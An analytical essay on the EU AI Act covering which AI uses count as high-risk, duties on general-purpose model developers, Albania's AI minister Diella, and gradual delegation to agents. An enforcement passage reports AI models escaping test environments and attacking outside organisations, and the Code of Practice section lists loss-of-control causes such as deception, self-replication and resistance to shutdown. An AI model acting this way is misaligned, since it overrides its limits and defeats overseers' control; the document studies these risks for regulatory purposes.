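The requirement of direct protection also excludes much of what an allocation agent would do. In a drought, a water company might use one agent to detect dangerous pressure in the pipes and another to divide the reservoir between farms and towns. The draft covers the pressure agent. The allocation agent could leave a district with too little water, but it would not count as a safety component because it does not protect the network from damage.

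Because the category is limited to critical entities, and an entity's status may be confidential, a provider may not know whether its customer makes its product high-risk. The Commission says that providers can choose to meet the high-risk requirements anyway, and that an entity can demand compliance in its contract without revealing its status (paragraph 191). The same software, posing the same danger, can still be high-risk at one utility and not at another because a member state has identified only the first as critical.

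### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, said that an AI system called Diella would manage and award all public tenders and make them completely free of corruption, according to Reporter.gr's *Ράμα*. The government gave no details of how people would oversee it. On 18 September parliament approved Rama's cabinet, which included Diella as minister of state for artificial intelligence.

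A year later, Diella had not taken over the tenders. ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026) reports that an investigation by the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network found its role in procurement still unclear. The head of the procurement agency told the network that the project was in development and that the agency's staff had only just finished the technical specifications. The government had never named anyone legally responsible for Diella's decisions, and the opposition Democratic Party had taken that question to the Constitutional Court. Prosecutors were also investigating AKSHI, the state agency that built and runs Diella, over allegedly rigged tenders, though there was no sign that anyone had used Diella's platform for them.

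In practice, Diella is mainly an assistant on e-Albania, the government's online services portal. 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* covers a November 2026 video message in which the avatar reports more than 3 million interactions and 160,000 documents, which are the government's own figures.

The plan for procurement has become more modest. In November 2026 the government presented a central purchasing body for the ministries. Rama said that technology would support every step but people would still make the decisions, according to the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, a government publication. Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model* reports that AI is to analyse risk and prepare documents, and that Diella is to keep a virtual file on each business so that companies no longer have to collect papers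 for every bid. Rama also announced a second system, Gjoni, for procurement procedures. In Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*, he says that, contrary to the original idea, the process will not end on Diella's screen and anyone with concerns can check it manually. The economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, aims to bring AI into procurement in autumn of the following year, according to the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*.

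The Act does not bind Albania, which hopes to join the EU by 2030. If it did, each of Diella's functions would have to be assessed separately to determine whether it is high-risk.

The assistant on e-Albania would fall outside the high-risk list as long as it only explains procedures and issues documents, though people would have to be told they are dealing with AI. If it began to judge who qualifies for a benefit, point 5(a) would apply. Preparing tender documents, keeping files on businesses and comparing companies' bids are also not on the list.

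Whether a risk-analysis agent is on the high-risk list depends on how it is used. An agent that looks for suspicious prices in bids is not on the list. If prosecutors used it to assess whether a named official was likely to commit an offence, the law enforcement entries could apply, and the Act prohibits such predictions if they rest solely on profiling. If the procurement agency used it to evaluate how its own officials behave at work, it would fall under the list's employment category.

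Rama's original promise, an AI that awards every public contract, would also have fallen outside the high-risk list. Annex III has no entry for procurement, and taking people out of the process does not change a system's class. The procurement agency would need trained overseers for software that ranked its job applicants, but Article 14 would not require any for software that awarded its contracts. An EU country that tried this would still have to follow procurement law, which entitles losing bidders to reasons and to a review of the award, whether a person or an AI made the choice.

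MIR Online's claim about public-sector decision tools is therefore wrong for Diella's best-known function, public procurement, though it would be right if Diella granted public benefits.

### Who gets something and how much there is

These entries mostly cover decisions about identified people and direct physical danger. Point 8(b) is a partial exception because it protects the result of a vote as well as the individual voter. The following table compares systems that work on the same subject. The Commission gives the examples on social housing, home care, pupils, judgments, demand forecasts, case assignment and border staffing. The others follow from its interpretation.

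| Subject | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Social housing | Ranking applicants for a flat | Deciding how many flats to build |
| Home care | Dividing hours among residents | Setting the total number of hours |
| Schools | Assigning pupils to schools | Drawing the catchment areas |
| Courts | Drafting a judgment | Assigning cases to judges, or drafting a statute |
| Electricity | Protecting a critical grid from damage | Forecasting demand |
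| Borders | Assessing the risk that a traveller poses | Using past document fraud to plan staffing |

In the Commission's border example, a system that analyses patterns of document fraud to inform general indicators or staffing is outside the high-risk entry on detecting and identifying people. If officials later apply those patterns to named individuals, the system is in scope because it then assesses an individual's risk.

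### The case for the line

The best argument for leaving rules and budgets off the high-risk list is that other people are already accountable for them. An AI-drafted bill has no legal force. Officials check it, a minister presents it, and members of parliament can amend it or vote it down in public, as they can a state budget. By contrast, an official usually refuses a housing application in private, among hundreds of others, and the applicant may be the only person who looks closely at the result. Human oversight therefore adds more to these decisions than to bills and budgets.

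Administrative law supports the same division. The law normally names who may issue a decree or award a contract, so a minister cannot escape responsibility by saying that software made the decision. Albania's experience seems to confirm this. The Constitutional Court case is about who is responsible for Diella, and the government has since promised that people will make the decisions. It's unclear whether the criticism caused that change, but no AI law required it.

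The Act is also a poor instrument for regulating policy. The Commission describes it as a product safety law (paragraph 447), and it rests on the EU's power to harmonise the internal market. A provider can test whether a system applies the rules on unemployment benefit correctly, because those rules give a right answer in most cases, but there is no right answer to how much a country should spend on the benefit. A high-risk entry for everything that informs policy might also cover any forecast or spreadsheet assistant in a finance ministry.

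### The case against it

The argument from political responsibility is awkward because the Commission rejects a version of it elsewhere. A hiring system stays high-risk even if a manager approves every choice, because people may rely on the output. A minister who signs a long decree drafted by an agent may rely on it just as much. Parliament is a better check than a single manager, since it includes people who want to find fault with the text. But many rules never reach parliament. Ministries and councils make decrees, funding formulas and internal instructions with much less scrutiny, and a local budget for home care may pass in one evening.

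Courts are not a full substitute either, because they readily examine whether an authority applied a rule correctly to one person but usually give it considerable freedom in dividing its money. A resident who loses five hours of care to another resident can ask why. If the resident loses those hours because the total budget was cut, the authority will answer that the budget is smaller, and an official who adopted the agent's figure may not be able to explain the cut any further.

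An error in an eligibility rule harms every household the rule applies to, while the same error in a single decision harms only one. This also weakens the claim that the listed uses are the ones where AI could do the most harm. The argument is less decisive than it sounds, because a faulty scoring system repeats its error too, and journalists and the opposition can notice a bad general rule more easily.

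The most practical objection is that authorities can restructure a decision so that it falls outside the high-risk list. Instead of using AI to rank applicants for social housing, a city could ask an agent to design a formula that awards points for each child and each year on the waiting list, then apply the formula in a spreadsheet. The AI would still determine who gets a flat, but it would not have evaluated any applicant. The Commission accepts, in a footnote about voting applications, that fixed scoring without any inference is not an AI system, so the spreadsheet would fall outside the Act. The rule on linked components in paragraph 75 would not apply either, because it covers only links between AI systems.

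The draft gives little support to the possible reading that designing criteria for ranking people is part of evaluating them, because paragraph 290 describes evaluation as generally resting on criteria defined beforehand. The formula also has advantages over an AI ranking, because the city can publish it, it treats equal cases equally, and an applicant can check the sum. But it doesn't show applicants why a child is worth ten points and a year of waiting only two. Councillors would be politically accountable for those weights if they had debated them, but if an official copied them from the agent's proposal, neither a council debate nor the oversight required by Article 14 would have given anyone the chance to question them.

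## The rules for the model beneath the agent

An agent that sets a company's budget is outside Annex III, but the Act may still regulate the model it runs on. Chapter V covers general-purpose AI models, and its duties depend mainly on what a model can do rather than how a particular customer uses it. It could therefore cover functions that Annex III leaves out. Nannini and colleagues point out that when an agent is built on another company's model, the Act regulates the two separately. Chapter V places duties on the model's developer, while the high-risk rules apply to the agent only if it is high-risk.

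### How a model comes to pose systemic risk

Every developer of a general-purpose model on the EU market has basic duties. According to the Arabic-language news site Arab48, these include keeping technical documentation, telling companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do, and publishing a summary of the training content.

The stricter duties apply only to models with systemic risk. Article 3(65) defines this as a risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, with a significant impact on the EU market, that can spread at scale through the products and companies that use them. The European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026, sets out two ways for a model to enter this class:

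- It has "high impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The Act presumes this if the developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) to train it.
- The Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. It has to consider the criteria in Annex XIII.

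A recital in the law firm Hannes Snellman's copy of *CHAPTER V* lists some of these criteria, including the number of business and end users, the model's level of autonomy, and the tools it can access. Autonomy can therefore help bring a model under the stricter rules, although it cannot make an AI system high-risk under Article 6. But the Commission assesses the model in general, so a company does not change the model's class by removing the approval steps from its budget agent.

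Article 55 gives the developer of such a model four further duties. It must evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests that look for weaknesses. It must assess and reduce systemic risks, record serious incidents and report them to the authorities, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks. Article 55 does not require anyone to oversee a product built on the model while the product is running.

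Few companies have these duties. The experts who drafted the detailed guidance on Article 55 assumed it would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers, according to their statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*.

### The Commission's answer on agents

The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* confirms that agents are not a separate category under the Act. An agent is an AI system and typically contains a general-purpose model, so the rules for both apply. The Commission lists the rules for the system as the bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting vulnerabilities, the transparency rules, and the high-risk requirements if the agent is high-risk. The Commission also says that a model's autonomy or tool use can be decisive when it designates the model as posing systemic risk, and that developers of such models must consider agentic use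 in their risk management.

This answer places every agent at least partly under the Act, but it does not create an oversight duty for agents outside the high-risk class. The Commission calls its considerations "only preliminary" and says it may develop strategies for the risks of agents if necessary. It has also invited bids for technical assistance on AI safety, and one part of the contract is for evaluating agents.

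### What the Code of Practice requires

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which independent experts wrote and the Commission published in July 2025, gives the details of Article 55. Its safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer should find, measure and limit systemic risks. A developer that signs the code must always examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for other systemic risks that its model could pose.

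The Code defines loss of control as the risk of "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Its list of possible causes includes misalignment with human intent or values, deception, self-replication, resistance to changes in the model's goals, and power-seeking.

The Code's testing rules also cover agents. Developers must test a model under conditions that match its expected use, for example with equivalent tools and supporting software. They must consider the products they plan themselves, as well as known products built on similar models if they cannot rule out that their own model will be used similarly. A developer that knows companies connect such models to accounting software should therefore test its model with comparable access. But these tests are for systemic risks, such as a model deceiving its users or resisting being shut down, so testers would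 not be looking for a model that underfunds maintenance.

The developer then decides whether the risks are acceptable. For each of the four named risks, it must define measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one the model has not reached. It adds a safety margin for uncertainty and may go ahead only if it finds each risk, and the overall risk, acceptable. If not, it must take measures such as adding safeguards or restricting or withdrawing the model, then assess the risks again. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the developer must repeat this process until every identified risk is acceptable.

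The developer sets these criteria itself. It must justify its decision in a report to the AI Office before putting the model on the market, but the Code does not require the Office's approval. The Code also requires evaluations by independent outside experts, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer cannot find qualified evaluators.

### Who has signed

Providers covered by Article 55 must comply with it whether or not they sign the voluntary Code. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories to the whole Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show in other ways that it meets its transparency and copyright duties. Meta is not on the list, and Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025)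 reported that the company had said it would not sign.

Signing the Code brings a practical advantage, because the European Commission says it will focus its enforcement on whether signatories follow it. However, following the Code does not conclusively prove that a developer complies with the Act.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The model rules have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand information from developers under Article 91 and, if that is not enough, evaluate a model itself under Article 92, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Failures such as inadequate safeguards can bring fines of up to 15 million euros or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*,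 a report by the Swiss news agency AWP.

The AI Office sent its first information requests in late August. Mondaq dates them to 29 August, but *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, gives 24 August. Because of Mätzler's work, the earlier date may be more reliable. Some requests concerned safety, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

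The Commission then turned to agents that had attacked other organisations. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Bloomberg's unnamed sources say that in October the Commission asked both companies about the incidents, and that it plans to open formal proceedings in December or January. A Commission spokesperson said it had so far only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

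Whether the Act covers these incidents is disputed, because they happened during testing. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers contest the Act's reach. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as saying that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. As signatories to the Code, OpenAI and Anthropic recognise that they should assess risks during development too, so they are in a weaker position to object than other developers. But a voluntary code cannot extend the Act, so a court could still side with the companies.

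These cases concern models that broke out of their test environments. The AI Office would have no comparable reason to act over an agent that manages a budget as its owner asked, inside the owner's software.

### One agent and one company's budget

Suppose a software firm builds a budget agent on a model with systemic risk and sells it to a manufacturer with 400 employees. At first, the manufacturer's finance director checks every figure the agent proposes. After a year of sensible budgets, the director approves new ones without reading them.

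The model's developer must evaluate the model, decide whether its systemic risks are acceptable, and give the software firm information about the model's capabilities and limits. After release, the developer must monitor the model for signs that the risks have become unacceptable. Chapter V places no duty on the software firm or the manufacturer unless one of them becomes a model provider. Recital (b) of the Code's safety chapter states that the chapter is relevant only to providers of models with systemic risk "and not AI systems".

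The Code does use the word "oversight" for people's responsibilities, but only within the developer. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists risk oversight as one of four responsibilities that a developer must assign, along with risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The people in these roles supervise how the developer manages risk and have no part in the manufacturer's budget.

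Little changes if the model's developer also sells the budget agent. The Code then requires the developer to monitor the model as part of that product, and, according to Mondaq, the AI Office supervises both the model and the system. But the Act imposes no oversight duty on the system for the AI Office to enforce.

Other laws may fill some of the gap. Nannini and colleagues list data protection law as applying to a finance agent that processes invoices and triggers payments, along with EU financial market law if the agent gives investment advice. Neither law would normally require the manufacturer's finance director to read the budget.

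The model developer's duties depend on which model the software firm chooses. Budgeting may not need one of the most advanced models. If the firm uses a model that is below the training threshold and that the Commission has not designated, Article 55 does not apply, even though the finance director may rely on the agent just as much.

### Whether gradual handover counts as loss of control

The finance director's behaviour raises the question of whether "loss of control" in the Code includes people who willingly stop exercising control. Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* notes that laws, company policies and the Code use the term, but that policymakers lack a shared understanding of what it means in practice. The Code's wording supports a narrow reading better than a broad one.

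On the narrow reading, the Code covers only models that people can no longer direct. The manufacturer can still direct its agent, change its instructions or switch it off, but chooses not to. The causes the Code lists, such as deception and resistance to new goals, are all properties or actions of a model, and they do not include a customer's trust. The requirement for capability tiers also supports this reading. The manufacturer came to rely more on its agent over the year, but the model stayed the same, so its capability tier would not have changed.

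The broad reading relies on the word "ability". If the manufacturer dismisses the staff who understood its finances, it still has a stop button but may no longer be able to draw up a budget without the agent. Arguably it has then lost the ability to direct the agent reliably, because nobody can tell whether an instruction is sensible. The Code says that the risk "may emerge" from the listed causes, so the list need not be complete. It names the level of human oversight, the number of business users and inappropriate use of the model among the possible sources of systemic risk. Signatories also recognise that they should consider current adoption rates when identifying risks and interpret the Code in light of its purpose.

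Under these passages, a developer must consider widespread reliance on its model. But they treat reliance as a source of risk, which does not make it a loss of control. One company's dependence would also fall outside the Act's definition of systemic risk, which requires a significant impact on the EU market and the potential to spread at scale. The broad reading becomes plausible only if thousands of companies can no longer manage without agents built on the same model.

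Gradual handover fits better among the other risks that developers must consider. The Code's examples of these include risks to economic security and democratic processes, and risks from concentration of power. If capability tiers do not suit such a risk, a developer may judge whether it is acceptable by other criteria, such as the share of customers who let the agent act without approval. But the risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. A developer could argue that people also come to rely on spreadsheets and consultants, so its model poses no systemic risk of this kind. The AI Office could disagree, but none of the enforcement steps reported so far concerned this question.

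### Regulating the model or its use

The best argument for regulating models is that a model has the same capabilities whatever it is used for. One model may run a budget agent, a hiring agent and a ministry's drafting tool, so a tendency to deceive would put all three at risk, whether or not Annex III lists them. The developer is best placed to find and fix such a flaw, and the AI Office has only a handful of developers to supervise. The model rules also require tests with tools before release, while Article 14 does not apply to listed uses until December 2027. Lawmakers who regulate by listing uses have to anticipate what people will do with AI, which is hard because people keep finding new uses.

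The main objection is that a developer cannot see how its customers come to depend on an agent. Its risk assessment is the same whether a manufacturer's finance director checks every figure or approves them unread. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents widen the information gaps between model developers, system providers and deployers. They also expect that rules built around separate models or systems will probably fail to address risks that arise when people use agents in real settings. The same criticism applies to Article 14, but Article 26 at least gives duties to the organisation that uses a high-risk system.

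The Code suggests that developers collect user feedback, talk to the people affected and analyse logs in ways that protect privacy. Logs might show that customers interrupt their agents less often than before, but they would not show whether the finance director had read the budget before approving it, or whether anyone at the company could still prepare one. If the software firm downloads an openly available model and runs it on its own servers, the developer may have no logs.

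A developer could address reliance without observing it, because the Code lists licence changes and usage restrictions among the ways to make a risk acceptable. The developer could, for example, forbid customers to let agents commit large sums without a person's approval. The manufacturer would then have to keep a person involved under its contract, not under Article 14. The Code requires such a step only if the developer considers a systemic risk unacceptable without it, and a budget that nobody read at one company is unlikely to meet that test. A developer that imposed the condition anyway might lose customers to a competitor that did not.

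## Delegation that builds up across unlisted functions

A manufacturer whose finance director no longer reads the budget has handed one function to AI. A company that is happy with its first agent will probably buy another, and the effect of the twentieth agent on the company may depend on the nineteen before it. Accumulated delegation is all the functions that an organisation, or a whole society, has handed to AI. No oversight duty in the Act depends on that total.

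### An invented company

In this invented example, a furniture maker with 300 employees spends 50 million euros a year. It starts buying agents in January 2028, a month after the high-risk rules begin to apply to Annex III systems. It buys a separate system for each function and keeps unlisted agents out of decisions about staff, so the Commission's rule on split systems does not combine them. In the last column, an agent "decides" spending if it commits the money and nobody examines the purchase beforehand.

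| Year | Functions handed over that year | Total delegated | Of these, listed uses | Under Article 14 | Spending agents decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | Customer replies, invoice checks, demand forecasts, packaging orders, ranking applicants, booking interviews | 6 | 2 | 1 | €2 million (4%) |
| 2029 | Retail prices, advertising, transport, product texts, payment reminders, sorting complaints, staff appraisal | 13 | 3 | 2 | €10 million (20%) |
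| 2030 | Materials, supplier contracts, energy, maintenance, departmental budgets, investment proposals, assigning shifts by punctuality | 20 | 4 | 3 | €32 million (64%) |

The four listed uses are ranking applicants, booking interviews, appraising staff and assigning shifts. The booking agent falls outside the high-risk class under the Article 6(3) filter, because it only finds times for people a recruiter has already chosen. That leaves three agents under Article 14 and seventeen outside it.

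By 2030 the agents decide how to spend 32 million euros, including 18 million on materials, 5 million on transport, 4 million on energy and maintenance, 3 million on advertising and 2 million on packaging. Managers still decide on wages, rent, insurance and interest. None of the three agents under Article 14 commits any of the 32 million. The share of functions under Article 14 falls only slightly, from 17 percent in 2028 to 15 percent in 2030, while the share of spending that agents decide rises sixteenfold.

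Both measures are crude. The agent that divides money among departments limits what all the agents spending that money can do, but it adds nothing to the spending figure because the table already counts the money under them. Total delegation could also grow without any new purchase if managers stopped checking an agent they already had.

### Why the total triggers nothing

The furniture maker breaks no rule in the Act by doing this. The argument runs as follows:

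1. A provider classifies one system, by its intended purpose, before putting it on the market. It doesn't know which other agents the furniture maker runs, and the answer would not affect the classification.
2. Agents that work together count as one high-risk system only if they jointly serve a listed purpose. Sixteen unlisted functions remain unlisted however closely the company connects them.
3. A deployer's duties attach to each high-risk system separately. The furniture maker must appoint overseers for the ranking agent, the appraisal agent and the shift agent, and keep each one's logs.
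4. No oversight duty depends on how many functions a company has delegated, what share of its decisions agents make, or whether its staff could still do the work. The rules for models come closest, since the Commission may consider how many business users a model has. But that is a count of one model's customers, which reveals nothing about how much any of them has delegated.
5. The furniture maker can therefore go from no unlisted agents to sixteen without having to oversee any of them.

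Steps 1 and 3 follow from the Act's origin in product safety law. Rules for electrical appliances similarly make each heater safe but don't limit how many a household plugs into one circuit. Wiring rules and fuses deal with that. Whether other laws guard against the build-up of delegation to AI is a separate question, which the replies below take up.

### The scope gap and the unit gap

This result comes from two gaps in the Act, and closing one would leave the other open. The Act imposes no oversight duty on unlisted functions. It also regulates systems individually, so it does not address a company's growing reliance on all of them together.

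If the EU extended Articles 14 and 26 to every AI system, the furniture maker would need competent overseers for all twenty agents and a way to stop each one. This would help, because someone could catch a bad timber order and the company would have to keep at least one person who understood each function. But Article 26 sets no staffing ratio, so one manager could oversee nine agents, and nobody would have to look at all twenty together.

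That matters when the problem comes from the agents' combined decisions. The materials agent might favour one supplier because its prices are lowest. The contracts agent might then sign a five-year deal with that supplier to secure a discount, and the investment agent might propose machines that handle only that supplier's panels. An overseer could reasonably approve each step, yet the company would end up dependent on a single supplier without any human or AI having considered whether it should be.

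If companies had to report what share of their spending AI agents decide, authorities would learn something about the total amount delegated, but the requirement would not give anyone the power to stop a purchase.

Gardhouse and colleagues criticise the Act for assuming that a system has clear boundaries when it goes into use, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that lawmakers can divide responsibility neatly among the people involved. Agents strain all three assumptions. The unit gap remains even where the assumptions roughly hold, as they do for a packaging agent that does the same thing every week.

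### How far companies have gone

The invented furniture maker moves fast. For real companies, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), from the consulting firm McKinsey, reports a survey of 1,719 people in May and June. At organisations with annual revenue above one billion dollars, 40 percent of respondents said their employer was scaling agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. At smaller organisations, which would include the furniture maker, the share stayed at 22 percent. The share using AI of any kind in three or more business functions rose from 51 to 56 percent.

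McKinsey's survey (2025) found that most organisations scaling agents did so in only one or two functions, and that no function had more than 10 percent of respondents scaling them. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* reports 2026 figures of 12 percent in IT, 11 percent in knowledge management, 10 percent in software engineering and 3 percent in manufacturing. Annex III lists none of the three leading functions as such.

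These numbers support the claim that delegation is growing at large companies, but they don't measure how much has accumulated. Respondents describe their own employers, and McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI. A company counts as "scaling" agents whether it is expanding them in one function or twenty. The published figures also don't show how much money the agents commit or whether anyone approves it first.

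### AI research as an unlisted function

Anthropic reported a much steeper rise within its own company in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development. It stated that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development work as of August, up from under 1 percent in February. People still supervise the work Claude leads.

Anthropic rated itself using its own models, so there is reason to be careful with the figures. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that an internal survey in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. The September index uses a different method, so this criticism doesn't directly apply to it, but outsiders can't easily check either measure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks cannot show how much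 AI speeds up AI development and that this requires evidence from inside the companies. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* describes the weakness of relying on that evidence, which consists almost entirely of "patchy, voluntary releases".

The amount of work Claude leads is also not a measure of how much faster research gets. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic reported in August that its research was significantly faster with AI but did not believe it was moving twice as fast. One reason may be human code review, which The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports has become the bottleneck. That gives a company a reason to review less, which would increase delegation without adding any functions.

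AI research is an unusual function to delegate because its results improve the agents that take over other functions. Annex III does not list it, so Article 14's human oversight requirement does not apply to an agent that designs experiments or helps train its successor. The Act also has two easily confused exclusions for research, but this conclusion does not depend on them.

Article 2(6) excludes AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. An agent that a laboratory builds only to run its own experiments might qualify, although an authority could dispute that a company's product development is scientific research. Claude does not qualify, because Anthropic sells it for many other purposes.

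Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before release, an exemption Andon Labs' café could not use. It covers the product under development but not the tools researchers use to develop it. When Claude works on an unreleased successor, the Act generally does not apply to the work on the successor, but it still applies to the version of Claude already on the market.

For now, the exclusions make little difference to human oversight of AI research, because Annex III does not cover such research. If lawmakers added it, a laboratory could argue that Article 2(6) exempts its purpose-built research agent and that Article 2(8) exempts the development work.

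### The argument about gradual disempowerment

The furniture maker might be content with its twenty agents, and its customers might get cheaper tables. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) gives the best-known argument that such handovers could still add up to a serious loss for people in general.

"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that economies and states serve human interests fairly well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for instance by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. These institutions have also so far needed human work and thought to function, which forces them to keep people fed, educated and reasonably cooperative. If AI does the work, the second reason disappears and the first weakens, because a strike achieves little when nobody needs the strikers. This can happen without any AI seeking power, if companies and governments each follow their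 own incentives.

Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that keep strict human oversight to lose out to those that give it up. They also expect companies to stop investing in human skills that AI may soon replace, which makes the replacement more likely. For example, the furniture maker might stop training buyers in 2029 because it expects to get a materials agent in 2030. By then it would have few buyers left and would need the agent.

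They add that AI operates in a "regulatory vacuum" compared with human labour, which is subject to minimum wages, safety standards and social contributions. That was too strong for the EU even in January 2025, because the Act was already in force. The claim is more accurate for oversight of the sixteen unlisted functions.

The argument is most relevant to the unit gap. Kulveit and colleagues write that institutions can drift away from human interests even while each AI system follows its local instructions. An overseer who checks one agent against its instructions would find nothing wrong. Kulveit and colleagues therefore propose system-wide measures, including the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems primarily make and the amount they spend without supervision. The last column of the table above measures unsupervised spending on a small scale.

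They are less hopeful about oversight rules. They propose mandatory human oversight of critical decisions but expect such limits to serve mostly as "stopgaps", since the more a rule costs, the more companies gain by evading it. Countries that adopt such rules may also fall behind those that don't. On this view, extending Article 14 to all twenty functions would mostly be a temporary measure.

Even measuring the share may be hard, because a person will often remain involved. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI assistants, expects people to compete first with teams of humans and AI, and only later with autonomous agents. It warns that these mixed teams could outcompete people working alone even if their output reflects human values less well. A spending figure that counts only purchases nobody examined would miss those made by a manager who examines every order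 but always follows the agent's advice.

### What critics dispute

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he calls very rough notes, Tom Davidson accepts that competition could weaken most people's position. He doubts that it would disempower everyone unless the AI systems were misaligned, meaning that they pursued something other than what people wanted. He argues that if AI does all the work, the income goes to the owners of capital, who are human, and that an owner can stay competitive by letting agents make money without oversight. He thinks the likelier danger is that power concentrates in a few people, and he guesses that disempowerment of all humans despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment.

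The furniture maker's owners therefore lose little, since they still collect the profits and can sell the company. But its buyers, planners and managers lose the influence their judgement used to have on what the company did.

Davidson also questions whether handing over decisions is bad at all, since people are selfish and often incompetent, and an aligned AI might decide better. Refusing to delegate could then be "a grave mistake". This is a fair objection to any measure that counts a higher share of AI decisions as a loss. If the materials agent wastes less timber than the buyers did, an AI share of 64 percent may be better than one of 4 percent. But the objection depends on somebody having established how good the agents are. The furniture maker has to do that for the three agents under Article 14 but not for the others.

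In the comment thread *Also very rough response*, Kulveit replied that an institution's AI systems will serve the institution rather than the people nominally in charge of it. His example is the British tax authority, which still collects money in the king's name although the king no longer has much say over it. Another commenter objected that kings did not lose their power quietly, since Charles I was executed and James II was deposed. This weakens the analogy as a model of gradual change, but Kulveit's point still holds for companies, where a director can keep the title and sign the documents after agents have started making the actual decisions.

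Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises the argument on sociological grounds. He says scenarios like this one include only feedback that reinforces the risk and leave out the resistance that new technology usually provokes. People organise, governments intervene, and trends can branch or reverse. Albania's retreat from its plan to let AI award all public tenders may be an example.

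This criticism is partly unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do discuss why people might fail to resist, arguing that companies will use their growing wealth to influence the governments meant to restrain them. But Jedlička is right that they present little evidence about how strong the resistance would be. Some friction already seems to exist. In McKinsey's survey, about 20 percent of respondents said that AI operating costs had constrained their organisation's use of it, and the share reporting any effect on operating profit was unchanged at 37 percent. If companies gain so little, the pressure to give up oversight may be weaker than Kulveit and colleagues assume, at least for now.

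The unit gap exists even if all of these critics are right, because it follows from what the Act regulates. Their arguments bear on how much the gap matters, which also depends on scale. One company's reliance on agents is mostly its own problem, but the same reliance across most of an economy might also be a problem for others.

### The list and the worst harms

A defender of the Act can reply that Annex III already covers the uses that hurt people most. The European Commission describes the annex's eight areas as "particularly susceptible" to risk (paragraph 64) and says the listed uses can have serious consequences (paragraph 68). This looks right in the invented company, where the three agents under Article 14 can cause someone to lose a job, a promotion or a week's shifts, while a bad order for cardboard boxes costs the company money.

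The reply is mostly right for a single company. If the furniture maker fails because its agents tied it to one supplier, its staff and creditors suffer, but they would suffer just as much if a human buyer had made the same mistake, and insolvency law exists for such cases. Requiring human oversight of every purchasing agent would add costs and protect few rights.

The reply is weaker for organisations that people can't avoid, such as a town council. A council could delegate school catchment areas, bus timetables, building maintenance and the care budget to agents, and residents could not switch to another council without moving house. The reply is also weaker if thousands of companies use agents built on the same model, since a flaw in the model could affect all of them at once. Ranking each use separately by how much harm it can do would not reveal either problem.

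### Data protection law and company law

Another reply is that other law already requires human decisions. The usual example is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

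In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the lender draws strongly on the score. A company therefore can't always avoid Article 22 by having someone else act on the result.

At the furniture maker, Article 22 could apply to the agents that rank applicants, appraise staff and assign shifts, the same three that Article 14 covers. It might also apply to a customer-facing agent in unusual cases, such as refusing someone a contract. It does not apply to timber orders, because they are not decisions about a person, so it closes very little of the scope gap. It does not close the unit gap at all, because each person can invoke the right only for decisions about themselves.

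Human review can also take a decision out of Article 22's scope, if the reviewer has real influence over the result, but it does not change whether a system is high-risk under the Act.

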